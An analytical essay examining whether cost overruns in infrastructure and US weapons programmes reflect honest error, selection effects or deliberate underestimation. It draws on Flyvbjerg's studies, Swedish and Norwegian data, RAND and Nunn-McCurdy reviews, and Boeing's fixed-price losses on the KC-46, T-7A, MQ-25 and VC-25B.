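Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that 258 projects could not represent the many thousands built during the period, and calculated that the study needed 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the size of a population hardly affects the sample size needed once the population is much larger than the sample. For example, an opinion poll in Iceland needs as many respondents as one in the United States. They are right about this, and their later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results.

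The sample was large, but the researchers said in 2002 that it was probably unrepresentative, because they had included every project for which they could get reliable data. They expected it to understate overruns, since managers with embarrassing figures tend to keep them private. A set of Swedish road projects from the national auditor, which should not have had this problem, did show larger overruns than the roads in the full sample. Notorious projects also attract researchers, and one source of the data was a book called *Great Planning Disasters*, so the sample may also have been biased towards larger overruns.

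The critics also cited a study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34 percent of projects overran. The study is poor evidence because the institute had no early cost figures for 68 percent of its projects and assumed that none of those had overrun early on. It had also removed 56 of the largest overruns from a set of 542 projects. Among 51 projects whose data its staff had collected themselves, 65 percent overran, by an average of 52 percent.

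Projects in general go over budget less often than "nine out of ten" times. Flyvbjerg's slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference cover 16,357 projects of all kinds, from an Oxford database as it stood in 2022. Almost 48 percent of them came in on or under budget.

#### Which estimate should count?

The objection to the baseline is more serious. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the budget used when deciding to build describes a project nobody has designed in detail, and that measuring from it inflates the overrun. They would measure from the budget when the work is contracted. They attribute many overruns to changes in what gets built. For instance, the Blue Line light railway in Los Angeles gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first budget.

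Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the question. They wanted to know whether politicians had accurate figures when they approved a project, so the baseline had to be the figures available at that time. They also regard changes in scope as a symptom of underestimation. Planners know that projects grow, and if they leave that growth out of the budget, the underestimate needs explaining. The 2002 paper describes "salami tactics", in which promoters introduce the costs one slice at a time.

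A planner who leaves out fences because he knows that including them would get the project rejected has misled the people who approve it. If residents demand fences five years later and the council agrees, nobody was misled. Both cases produce the same overrun against the early budget, so the size of an overrun can't show whether the planner misled anyone.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in 2018 that there never was one, and that Flyvbjerg had called delusion and deception complementary in 2009. That is true of the later work, but the 2002 paper rejected optimism as a primary cause because experienced planners would learn. The 2018 reply relies heavily on Kahneman and Tversky's research, in which experienced people often fail to learn, and this undercuts the original case for lying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues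 also repeated that honest errors would be close to random, although Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown five years earlier why they need not be.

### When is the decision really made?

In Sweden, the size of the measured overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024, published in a transport journal in 2025) follows projects through the national investment plans from 2010 to 2022. Between a project's first appearance in a plan and the point when it was ready for construction, its estimated cost rose by almost 60 percent on average. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average only 4 percent above the estimate at the government's final go-ahead, with a median of 1 percent.

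Swedish forecasters appear nearly unbiased if overruns are measured from the go-ahead, but Eliasson argues that the go-ahead is seldom the real decision. Governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the plan, so they in effect commit themselves on the basis of the early estimate. *The Weak Spot of Infrastructure BCA* (2022), a study of seven Swedish road and rail projects with massive overruns, attributes this to the rest of society treating the plan as a promise.

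The errors in the early estimates were also skewed. The most common change in cost was close to zero, and costs rose by 20 percent or less in half of the projects, but a minority had very large increases that pulled up the average. Eliasson infers that the early estimates give a project's most likely cost, not its average cost. An honest estimator who adds up the most likely cost of each step makes the same mistake.

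Eliasson doubts that Sweden's Transport Administration understates costs on purpose, because its total budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. He is affiliated with the agency, but his argument is sound for the agency itself. Outside promoters of a road or railway do have a motive to understate costs, and sometimes the government orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly. Eliasson thinks it may be impossible to know how much of the early underestimation comes from misrepresentation, optimism or selection. The accuracy of late estimates doesn't settle the question, since a promoter has little reason to keep a figure low once the project is safe.

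Norwegian evidence points to the same stage. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) describes a study by Andersen and others of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large cost increases. On average, costs rose by about 350 percent before construction and about 45 percent during it. Much of the early increase came from changing ambitions, as when a plan to upgrade an old ski jump became two new hills and a large arena. But some underestimates looked strategic. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the new roads it needed, which later became a separate project and cost more than the opera house. Where one body paid and another benefited, the beneficiary often understated the costs or overstated the benefits.

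Andalib and Mills conclude that if optimism and misrepresentation matter, they matter mainly in this early phase. They found researchers still divided over the root causes. As evidence, they cite both Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui and a 2025 paper by Cantarelli, Davis, Pinto and Turner on the promises and problems of reference class forecasting, which bases forecasts on the results of similar finished projects. Chantal Cantarelli was one of Flyvbjerg's co-authors on the 2018 reply.

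More research of the same kind may not end the dispute. Of the 108 papers that Andalib and Mills read closely, 61 percent relied on people's opinions, usually by asking them to rate a list of possible causes. Estimators can't report that they fooled themselves, and they have good reason not to admit that they lied.

### Promoters' budgets and contractors' bids

The estimates in the 258-project study came mostly from public promoters and their consultants, often before any contractor had made an offer. Suppose a city approves a tunnel at 100, signs a construction contract for 130, and ends up paying 135. In Flyvbjerg's statistics this is a 35 percent overrun, but the contractor's price was only 4 percent too low, and the contractor may have had nothing to do with the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors.

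Promoters and contractors also face different penalties. The official in Wachs's story wanted a federal grant and could blame his staff when the forecast proved wrong. A contractor that signs a fixed-price contract at the same false figure may have to pay the difference. The interviews therefore show that professionals will understate costs when a low figure wins money and somebody else pays for the overrun. Contractors with cost-reimbursement contracts are in a similar position, but many other contractors are not.

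Studies that do measure overruns from the contract disagree. Love had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects measured this way, though these include extra work that the client ordered. The Swedish go-ahead estimates, which also come late in the process, were almost right on average. Eliasson mentions an Italian study with the opposite pattern to Sweden's, in which public authorities overestimated what they would need and large overruns still occurred during construction. He suggests that the authorities may have set aside too much, leaving room for opportunistic behaviour once work began. That most naturally points to contractors, though a generous budget also makes it easier for the authority to approve extras of its own.

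## How much of the cost growth in US weapon programmes comes from bad estimates?

The Pentagon reports the costs of its largest weapon programmes to Congress at least once a year. Researchers have used these reports to separate the effects of bad estimates from those of later changes of plan. The share of cost growth they attribute to bad estimates ranges from about a sixth to a little over half. But government offices set most of the baselines, so even an exact figure would be weak evidence of how often contractors underestimate, on purpose or not.

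### How researchers measure the growth

In *Selected Acquisition Report Data and Analytics*, Leonard and Wallace describe a RAND database of more than 5,000 of these reports, from over 300 programmes. RAND usually compares a programme's latest cost with its estimate at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to full development. Only 36 of the 111 Air Force programmes in the database were suitable for this comparison. Most of the other 75 had no Milestone B estimate, because they started reporting later. Some were too new, and the Pentagon had cancelled others before they delivered much. Cancelled programmes may include some of the worst estimates, so leaving them out could make the record look better than it was.

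As with infrastructure projects, measured cost growth depends heavily on the baseline. When a weapon programme's estimate rises, the Pentagon can adopt the higher figure as a new baseline, and growth measured from there looks much smaller. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, which sets legal limits on growth in unit cost, uses both the original and current baselines. McNicol (2012), in *Decisions Made During Program Execution as a Root Cause of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, explains that a breach is "critical" if the unit cost is at least 50 percent above the original baseline or 25 percent above the current one.

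RAND removes inflation from its growth figures because the people who run weapon programmes can't control it. But assumptions about inflation can affect a programme's reported cost. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 32 programmes closely. Apart from cancelled programmes, the largest one-year fall in cost was for a Navy aircraft, due to a change in the inflation calculations.

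Changes in quantity are more confusing. Suppose the Air Force plans to spend $2 billion developing an aircraft and then buy 100 of them at $80 million each. It later decides it needs only 50, and nothing else changes.

| | Plan | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $2 billion | $2 billion | none |
| Production, at $80 million each | $8 billion | $4 billion | −50% |
| Total cost | $10 billion | $6 billion | −40% |
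| Cost per aircraft | $100 million | $120 million | +20% |

The total falls by 40 percent, but each aircraft costs 20 percent more because fewer of them share the development cost. Nobody made an estimating error. Researchers can correct for the change by comparing costs for the same number of units. For the F-16 fighter, RAND measured cost growth on the 650 aircraft in the original plan, although the Air Force later planned to buy 2,165. The Nunn-McCurdy limits have no such correction, so a cut in quantity alone can put a programme in breach. McNicol reports that this was the main reason the Navy's DDG-1000 destroyer breached the limits.

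Averages can also mislead. If nine programmes of $1 billion each grow by 10 percent and one of $41 billion grows by 60 percent, the simple average is 15 percent. Weighted by dollars, it is 51 percent. The simple average better shows how accurate estimates usually are, and the weighted average better shows how much extra money the government has to find.

In 2006, RAND put average cost growth for completed programmes at 46 percent. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007) found that growth in development costs had stayed high for three decades without significant improvement. According to a RAND brief republished by DefenceTalk, this was still true when the researchers weighted programmes by dollars or adjusted for the mix of weapons.

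### What RAND counted as error

RAND tried to separate the causes of cost growth in 35 mature programmes similar to those the Air Force manages (Bolten, *Sources of weapon system cost growth*, 2008). It sorted the growth into four categories: errors in estimation and scheduling, government decisions, financial matters and miscellaneous causes. Based on simple averages, government decisions account for more than two thirds of the total. The table shows the main contributions, in percentage points of growth over the baseline.

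| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Government decisions: changes in quantity | 22 |
| Government decisions: changes in requirements | 13 |
| Government decisions: changes in schedule | 9 |
| Errors: cost estimating | 10 |
| Financial and miscellaneous causes together | under 4 |

Cost estimating was the only large item among the errors. The three decision items add up to 44 percentage points. If they make up nearly all of the decisions category, total growth was roughly 65 percent, and cost estimating caused about a sixth of it.

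That share depends heavily on whether changes in quantity count as cost growth. These figures are for total cost, so the 22 points mean that the government on balance bought more than it had planned. Paying more for more weapons isn't really an overrun. Without those 22 points, cost estimating would account for nearly a quarter of the remaining growth.

Schedule changes are harder to interpret. If a missile costs more than expected, the service may buy fewer each year over a longer period, which raises the cost of each one further. The immediate cause is a government decision, but the service might not have made it if the original estimate had been right.

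### Reviews of programmes that broke the limits

Since 2009, US law has required the Pentagon to look for the root cause of every critical breach. According to *Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, by Diehl, Gould and Lo, the Pentagon completed fourteen of these analyses in 2010 and 2011, with help from RAND, the University of Tennessee and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. McNicol, who worked at IDA, compared the results for four programmes in detail. The figures below are percentage points of growth in unit cost.

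| Programme | Unrealistic baseline | Later decisions and problems | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Minehunting System | 14 | 65 | 6 | 85 |
| Global Hawk surveillance drone | 21.5 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 47.1 |
| Chemical weapons destruction (ACWA) | 21.9 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 41.6 |
| F-35 fighter | 20 | 8 | 29 | 57 |

The share of cost growth due to the baseline estimate ranges from about a sixth for the minehunting system to just over half for the chemical weapons programme. Programmes that breach the limits are unusual, so we can't take these shares as typical.

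The minehunting system's baseline did not use cost data already available from two earlier production lots. The Navy later cut the planned quantity by just over half, which added 35 points, because it preferred another system for hunting submarines. It also kept ordering early production units after tests showed they were unreliable. Global Hawk's managers left equipment they knew they would need out of the cost estimate, which added 9.7 points. McNicol calls this a "self-inflicted wound" but lists those points as unclassified because it is debatable whether the missing equipment counts as cost growth.

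On the F-35, using the wrong rates for future price increases added 14 points, and underestimating the aircraft's weight added 6. A redesign added the most, at 26 points. RAND and IDA both investigated the programme, but neither worked out how much of the growth came from decisions by Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. IDA concluded that government actions mattered significantly more than the contractor's problems in carrying out the work.

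RAND also studied six Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth. Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015), in *Extreme Cost Growth*, concluded that none had been ready for approval at Milestone B. For many of them, officials had adopted unrealistically optimistic estimates even though more realistic independent ones were available.

### Why would a programme office want a low number?

Managers of weapon programmes in the armed services have to compete with other programmes for money. McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)*, argues that this competition explains many of the unrealistic baselines. The Pentagon reviews programmes one at a time at Milestone B, so there is no overall spending limit at that stage. Each service does face a limit when it draws up its budget, and a manager who expects to lose out there with a realistic figure has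 a reason to find a lower one.

McNicol, who used to oversee reviews of the services' estimates for the Secretary of Defense's staff, lists many ways to lower an estimate without changing the weapon. A manager can assume that the aircraft will be lighter, that programmers can reuse more old software, or that the factory will build more units each year than the budget is likely to allow, and can also count the same saving twice. Reviewers often find these assumptions hard to disprove, and the costs reappear once work is under way.

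Senior officials could reject such estimates but seldom did. An earlier IDA study found both the service's estimate and an independent one for 25 programmes approved between 1985 and 1998. Cost became an issue in only eight of the reviews, and officials changed the programme or its funding in at most three. McNicol thinks accepting a low baseline could be reasonable when money was short, because the alternatives were to cancel programmes, delay them or settle for less capable weapons. Some officials also saw little harm in cost growth, since most programmes survived it.

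Senior officials caused some of the bad baselines, for instance by ordering an unsuitable type of contract or an unrealistic schedule. McNicol attributes the growth at least partly to initiatives like these in 14 of 55 programmes whose costs grew by at least 50 percent.

#### Growth in lean and generous years

If competition for money leads to low estimates, costs should grow more in programmes approved when budgets are tight. McNicol tested this on 156 completed programmes, using unit costs adjusted for inflation and quantity.

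| Period of approval | Average growth, lean years | Average growth, generous years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

After McNicol allowed for changes in policy and the length of each programme, cost growth was still about 23 percentage points lower for programmes approved in years of generous funding. It was about 16 points lower for high-priority programmes, which have less need of a low estimate to win funding. Chance alone could have produced either difference, but was unlikely to (p = 0.07 for each). The whole model explains only a quarter of the variation between programmes.

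An IDA paper raises another possibility, that programmes approved in lean years grow in cost because the services add capabilities when money returns. McNicol's figures partly support this. Each year of generous funding after approval added about 3.7 points of growth, and a lean year added almost nothing. In his model, unrealistic baselines account for just under a third of the growth in programmes approved in lean years. Unpublished Pentagon data imply that baselines account for about 55 percent, and a third or more of the growth in those data came from added capabilities and other changes to the programmes.

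Honest selection could also explain the difference between lean and generous years. When money is short, fewer programmes get funding, and Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that a higher threshold means larger underestimates among the projects that pass it. High-priority programmes are more likely to be funded whatever their estimates, so selection should affect them less, and their costs did grow less.

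The statistics therefore can't show that managers lowered their estimates on purpose. McNicol's experience of the reviews is better evidence that some did, but his job was to challenge the services' numbers, so he may judge them more harshly than the managers would. RAND's extreme cases also count against a purely innocent explanation, because officials had a realistic estimate and chose a lower one.

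In *Can We Explain Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs?*, McNicol compared three explanations with the record of 123 programmes: the conventional wisdom, a RAND study of the best and worst cases, and a recent model of root causes. None of them adequately explained the cost growth, especially in programmes where it was between 30 and 100 percent.

### Sentinel and the latest figures

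In June 2025 GAO reported that the combined cost estimates of 30 major programmes had risen by $49.3 billion in a year. The Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile made up 73 percent of the rise (Bertuca, 2025, *GAO tallies nearly $50B in Pentagon weapons cost growth, increased delays*). In July 2026 GAO reported a further rise of $51.8 billion in programmes it had covered the year before. Among the 32 it examined closely, two of the largest increases came from buying more aircraft carriers and from the rising cost of the Columbia submarine. GAO recorded the Army's cancellation of its M-10 Booker combat vehicle as a 62 percent fall in cost.

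Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III missile, along with more than 600 silos, command bunkers and other facilities in five states. The Air Force told Congress in January 2024 that Sentinel would cost 37 percent more than projected, and officials blamed inflation and unexpected infrastructure costs, according to FAS's *“Critical” Overrun of Sentinel ICBM Program Demands Government Transparency*. By July the Department of Defense had estimated that a modified programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the Milestone B estimate of September 2020. Most of the growth was in the launch facilities and command centres.

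The Pentagon kept Sentinel going but withdrew its Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. The Pentagon did not release its root-cause analysis, as the Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up*, and GAO's own examination of the causes is in a restricted report. The fullest public official account is in GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). It lists the lack of an integrated master schedule, immature software tools and processes, and an unfinished launch facility design among the deficiencies that led to the breach.

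These causes suggest that the Air Force set the 2020 baseline before it knew what it was going to build. They don't show whether anyone knew the baseline was too low. The $140.9 billion isn't a reliable final figure either, because the designs for the silo and the launch control centre were still unfinished in 2026.

### What the estimating share says about contractors

Before Milestone B, the programme office usually prepares one cost estimate and an independent government body prepares another. According to Leonard and Wallace, officials reconcile the two into a single figure for the service, which becomes the baseline if the Pentagon approves the programme. A contractor's bid may influence that figure but is separate from it. Bolten attributes 10 points of growth to cost-estimating errors in this government baseline.

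Contractors can still be partly responsible. The Pentagon usually awards the main development contract at about the time of Milestone B, so the programme office has probably seen what the contractors say they can do. If a contractor promises that a new design method will save a fifth of the engineering hours, the office may put that saving in its own estimate. A manager who needs a low number to win funding has little reason to question it. The result would count as an estimating error whether the contractor misled the office, both were optimistic, or both had doubts and kept quiet.

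The estimating share could therefore be higher or lower than the share of growth caused by lying. It includes growth from honest selection, oversights and wrong assumptions about future prices, but researchers can record growth caused by a deliberately low estimate under another heading.

Suppose the estimators in the earlier example, which had a baseline of 100 aircraft at $80 million each, knew that each aircraft would cost $100 million. When the true cost emerges, the Air Force keeps to its $8 billion production budget and buys 80. The total cost, including development, is still $10 billion, so a measure that ignores quantity shows no growth. The cost per aircraft, including development, rises from $100 million to $125 million. Of that increase, $20 million is the higher production cost and $5 million comes from spreading development over fewer aircraft. A researcher might reasonably attribute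 the $5 million to a government decision about quantity, although the false estimate caused all of it.

Changes in requirements can also hide a low estimate if somebody left out a feature that everyone knew the weapon would need. A contractor's false progress reports might appear as a schedule problem or poor management. When a contractor underbids on a fixed-price contract and absorbs the loss, as Boeing has on the KC-46 tanker, much of the error may never show up in the government's costs.

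## What do contractors' losses on fixed-price development contracts show?

Boeing has recorded losses of more than $9 billion on the KC-46, a tanker that refuels aircraft in flight. A loss that large seems to show that Boeing's low bid was an honest mistake. The argument is that firms underbid on purpose because they expect to gain by it, so a firm that loses billions of its own money must have believed its bid.

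The argument treats the loss as one error, but it can have two parts:

loss = (expected cost − price) + (actual cost − expected cost).

A firm's loss on a fixed-price contract is the loss it planned when it bid plus the amount by which the actual cost exceeded its private forecast. A firm that loses $10 million may have planned to lose that much and forecast the cost exactly, or it may have planned to earn $5 million and underestimated the cost by $15 million. The accounts look the same either way, and firms rarely publish what they expected. Boeing did so for its Air Force tanker and later for a Navy drone.

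### Boeing's bid for the tanker

The Air Force awarded Boeing the tanker contract on 24 February 2011, after a competition with EADS, Airbus's parent company. It was a fixed-price incentive contract to develop four aircraft, with options to buy 175 more at firm or maximum prices already agreed. On 25 April, Boeing told the Air Force that its projected cost was above the ceiling price it had offered. An Air Force spokesman, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2011), said that Boeing had broken no rules.

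The Washington Examiner's *Boeing projects about $300 million overrun on tanker contract* (2011) reported the first figure for the gap, citing anonymous officials. Boeing confirmed that it expected to exceed the ceiling but did not confirm the amount. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Aircraft* (2012) gives more exact amounts from a year after the award.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Target price | 4,394 |
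| Ceiling price | 4,898 |
| Boeing's estimate | 5,164 |
| Government's estimate | 5,351 |

By then Boeing expected to spend $266 million more than the Air Force would pay. Shay Assad, the Pentagon's director of procurement policy, had told a congressional hearing in October 2011 that any cost above the ceiling was "Boeing's nickel, not ours", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Update on KC-46A and Legacy Aerial Refueling Aircraft Programs* (2012).

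HeraldNet's *McCain calls Boeing's tanker cost overruns 'unacceptable'* puts the bid's target cost, which was below the ceiling, at $3.9 billion, over a billion dollars less than Boeing's projection. The Air Force had agreed to pay 60 percent of overruns up to the ceiling price, so it would pay about $500 million more than the target price. Senator John McCain complained that this encourages contractors to bid low, because taxpayers cover part of the overrun. He was right about the incentive, but the Air Force had not counted on paying the target price, since its cost baseline allowed $5.3 billion for the contract, according to GAO.

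It is fairly clear that Boeing bid low on purpose. The Air Force said that Boeing had "proposed" a ceiling below its projected cost, which implies that Boeing already had the projection when it bid. Boeing's spokesman would not say when the company had made the projection, so it may have risen after the award. But Boeing disclosed the gap soon after the Air Force had committed itself, which fits a deliberately low bid.

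Boeing was buying in, and the gain it hoped for was mostly outside the contract. It could not expect much help from change orders, because any change that affected the tanker's requirements, cost or schedule needed approval from the Air Force's top acquisition official, who had to consult the Secretary and the Chief of Staff. The options had also fixed or capped the price of the next 175 aircraft. Boeing's spokesman said the company still expected to make money on the programme and pointed to decades of further tanker sales and services. Industry officials told *Washington Watch* that Boeing also needed to stop EADS from opening an aircraft factory in the United States.

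#### Signs that Boeing believed its own projection

The government's estimate was less than 4 percent higher than Boeing's, and the government didn't have Boeing's reasons to play down the cost. That makes it less likely that Boeing privately expected to lose $3 billion when it admitted to a planned loss of $300 million. Assad told reporters that the Pentagon had "no reason to believe that Boeing’s estimate is inaccurate". He predicted that Boeing would make money on the tanker if it managed the work carefully, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

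Boeing's schedule also suggests honest optimism. The contract required 18 tankers by August 2017, and Boeing's internal plan was to deliver them that March, but by October 2018 it had still not delivered the first one. A company that secretly expected serious trouble would have had little reason to plan on finishing early, though managers do sometimes set early dates to hurry their staff.

The Pentagon's testing office thought the flight-test programme could not be carried out as planned. The programme's manager worried about Boeing's suppliers and about a plan to overlap two safety certifications, but he thought Boeing would probably meet the August date. Boeing and its customer both seem to have been optimistic because the aircraft was a version of the 767 airliner, which Boeing already knew how to build.

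### How much of the tanker loss did Boeing plan?

Reports in January 2026 gave three different totals for Boeing's losses on the KC-46 tanker: more than $7 billion (Breaking Defense, *Boeing runs up fresh $565M loss on KC-46 tanker*, 2026), more than $8 billion (Defense News, 2026) and $9.55 billion (Everstine, *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge*, 2026). The charges Boeing announced over the years support the highest figure.

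| Period | Loss, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Up to April 2022 | more than 5,000 |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 1,200 |
| 2023 | 309 |
| 2024 | 2,002 |
| 2025 | 714 |
| Total | more than 9,225 |

The first row comes from Government Executive's *Boeing’s Low-Ball Defense Bidding Has Come Back to Bite Them*, the second from Selinger's *Boeing defence business takes big loss in Q3* (2022), and the third from Defense Daily (2024). The figures for the last two years come from Boeing's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators. The figure of "more than $7 billion" is therefore true but well out of date.

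Boeing's planned loss of $266 million to $300 million is about 3 percent of the $9.55 billion total, or about 4 percent of the $7 billion total. On either total, its forecast error was more than 20 times the planned loss.

A serious weakness of this comparison is that the planned loss was on the development contract alone, whereas the later losses include production. Boeing says the development contract and the 12 production lots ordered so far are worth about $32 billion in total. It may also have knowingly underpriced some of the production aircraft, in which case it planned to lose more than $300 million. Its statement that it expected to make money on the programme is evidence against this, but doesn't rule it out. It might be fairer to use the losses up to October 2018, before Boeing had delivered any tankers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aperture* (2018) put these at nearly $3.5 billion,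 which would make the planned part about 8 or 9 percent.

Some of the later losses also had little to do with the original estimate. Boeing took a $661 million charge in October 2024 because of a machinists' strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* (2026). A year later it lost another $149 million on the tanker because of problems with a different aircraft, the 777X airliner. The $565 million charge in January 2026 came mostly from higher costs of building the 767. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, said the company had made a "conscious decision" to keep more staff on the work so it could deliver on time. An estimator in 2011 could have allowed for strikes and supply problems in general, but not for a staffing decision Boeing made 15 years later.

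#### A loss is also a forecast

Boeing may not have spent all of this money yet. When a company expects a contract to cost more than it will bring in, it records the whole expected loss at once, including losses on work it hasn't done yet. Accountants call this a *reach-forward loss*. Each new charge therefore means Boeing has raised its estimate of the final cost.

Boeing raised its estimate for the tanker in 2018, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. If each new estimate had taken full account of the problems known at the time, we would expect some of the later revisions to be downward. Anchoring on the earlier figures could explain these repeated increases. But Boeing also had shareholders to reassure, so a series of small increases doesn't prove that its underestimates were honest.

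### Planned losses on a trainer and a drone

In 2018 Boeing again bid low and acknowledged it soon after winning. The Air Force chose it to build the T-7A, a jet for training pilots, and the Navy chose it to build the MQ-25, a drone that refuels fighters from aircraft carriers. Boeing took charges of $691 million on the two programmes in the quarter it won them. Defense Daily puts the charges at $540 million after tax and quotes Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, as saying that the strategy reflected "a commercial investment mindset". Aircraft makers often accept early losses on a new airliner because they hope to sell it for decades. Muilenburg valued the long-term market for the trainer at $40 billion and for the drone at more than $20 billion.

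The drone is the clearest case of a planned loss. Boeing recorded a loss of $291 million "in connection with winning the competition", according to its annual report. The development contract was worth $805 million at the time, so Boeing apparently expected to spend about $1.1 billion on it. Dave Calhoun, a director in 2018 and later chief executive, said of the trainer and the drone, "They were written off the day we took them."

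The prices surprised other people in the industry. The Air Force had estimated that the trainer would cost about $16 billion, and Boeing won with a bid of $9.2 billion. Northrop Grumman had already dropped out because the contract offered so little profit. Marillyn Hewson, then chief executive of Lockheed Martin, said her company would have lost more than $5 billion if it had bid Boeing's prices for the trainer, the drone and a helicopter contract that Boeing won in the same period. Her remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she was explaining three defeats to investors and Lockheed's costs may have been higher than Boeing's.

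She was nearly right about the size of the losses, though. The table leaves out some charges from 2022, so its totals are minimums. The trainer's planned loss is the $691 million minus the drone's share.

| Loss, millions of dollars | T-7A trainer | MQ-25 drone |
|---|---|---|
| On winning, 2018 | 400 | 291 |
| Early 2022 | 367 | – |
| 2023 | 275 | 231 |
| 2024 | 1,770 | 339 |
| Total | 2,812 | 861 |
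| Planned share, at most | 14% | 34% |

Calhoun blamed the trainer's 2022 loss on the pandemic and inflation, which nobody had expected when Boeing signed the contracts. This is a fair explanation for part of the loss. A company that promises prices for aircraft it will build years later has no protection if its suppliers raise theirs, and higher supplier costs on future aircraft caused most of the 2024 charge. But the pandemic can't explain the nearly $3.5 billion that the tanker had lost by 2018. Boeing also blamed part of the drone's 2024 loss on continuing design and software difficulties.

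#### Why did the tanker not make Boeing more careful?

When Boeing made these bids, it had already lost more than ten times as much on the tanker as it had planned to. Asked by an analyst about the danger of signing the same kind of contract again, Muilenburg said the risk was "dramatically different than tanker", because Boeing had started the tanker from a drawing-board design but had already flown two trainers 71 times.

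His answer is a good example of the inside view. The differences he named were real and test flights remove some risk, but they don't show how much suppliers will charge for several hundred aircraft over the next decade. Most of the trainer's loss came from those supplier prices. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said that its estimators had to use historical methods, whereas companies tend to look ahead to new technology. Boeing had designed the trainer entirely on computers and expected this to make it cheaper to build.

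Boeing's bid and its recorded losses on the trainer add up to about $12 billion, well below the Air Force's figure of $16 billion. This suggests that the saving was real but that Boeing was too optimistic about its size. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may not cover the same aircraft and services, and Boeing only began low-rate production in the second quarter of 2026, so its losses may still grow.

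Selection probably also contributed, by favouring the most optimistic bidder. Hewson's remark fits this, since Lockheed looked at the same jobs and expected to lose far more.

### Two aircraft for the president

Boeing's contract for the VC-25B, the next Air Force One, is a useful comparison because Boeing didn't have to beat a rival's price. Muilenburg negotiated the deal with Donald Trump in 2018, and Boeing agreed to convert two 747 airliners for a firm fixed price of $3.9 billion.

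Boeing lost $766 million on the work in the third quarter of 2022, $482 million in 2023, $379 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. Boeing (2026) reported another $280 million loss in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because it was adding production and certification staff and other resources. Those losses alone total almost $2 billion, about half the contract price, and Boeing doesn't expect to deliver the first aircraft until 2028.

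Choosing the lowest of several bids can't explain this loss. Buying in is not a convincing explanation either, because there are only two aircraft and no large market for more. Government Executive reports that Boeing did not expect to make much money on the job but took pride in it, so it may have accepted a small loss for prestige, but it would hardly have planned to lose $2 billion. According to the annual report, the 2024 loss came from higher costs due to design changes to the wiring and structure.

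That still doesn't show that Boeing's estimators believed the price. When a chief executive agrees on a price with a president, the estimators may have little say in it. Muilenburg could have been sincere while some of his staff had doubts, or everyone could have been equally wrong.

### How large a loss could a company plan?

A company that bids low on purpose won't plan to lose more than it hopes to gain elsewhere. This gives a rough upper limit on the planned part of a loss, even when outsiders don't know what the company expected.

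Boeing can't have planned most of its $9.55 billion loss on the tanker, because no plausible follow-on order could make up for it. In 2025 the Air Force said it would buy up to 75 more KC-46s without a competition, and Boeing expected to start negotiating the price in autumn 2026. Ortberg called the existing agreement "a bad contract for the last decade" and welcomed the chance to "reprice". To recover the whole loss from 75 aircraft, Boeing would have to make an extra $127 million on each. In 2012 the Air Force expected to pay an average of about $230 million for a production tanker. Recovering the $300 million would take only $4 million per aircraft.

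If Boeing negotiates a higher price for new tankers, it might not be recovering its old losses. The rule against recovering a buying-in loss through follow-on work doesn't require Boeing to sell new tankers below cost. If the price rises by $40 million per aircraft, officials will have to work out how much of the increase reflects current production costs.

Boeing seems to have been too optimistic about later sales as well as the cost. In 2011 it spoke of selling tankers around the world. The programme now totals 188 aircraft, including foreign orders, only nine more than the 179 in the Air Force's original plan. Industry officials also mentioned two later tanker competitions in 2011. These have not given Boeing a new contract so far, although the planned order for 75 tankers would let it avoid a competition.

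Other benefits are harder to measure. *Aperture* pointed out in 2018 that the trainer would keep Boeing's St. Louis factories open and its designers employed, so that it could compete for future combat aircraft. In the third quarter of 2026 the Navy selected Boeing to build its next fighter, the F/A-XX, according to Boeing. Nobody can say whether Boeing would have won without the trainer, but if that work helped, the low bid may have been worth more to Boeing than the trainer's accounts show.

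A large loss on a fixed-price contract is therefore good evidence that a company made a mistake, but not that it believed its price would cover its costs. In its tanker bid, Boeing knowingly offered a ceiling price about 5 percent below its projected cost. The projection itself was far too low, though probably honest.

The original argument also assumes that a company acts like one person spending their own money. Muilenburg ran Boeing's defence business when it underbid for the tanker, and he was chief executive when Boeing won the trainer and drone contracts. Shareholders paid for the losses, and by 2022 Calhoun was explaining them to investors. A manager who wins a contract can be promoted long before anyone knows what it will cost, so a loss to the company doesn't show that the people who set the price expected to suffer from it.

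## What did the A-12 contractors know, and when?

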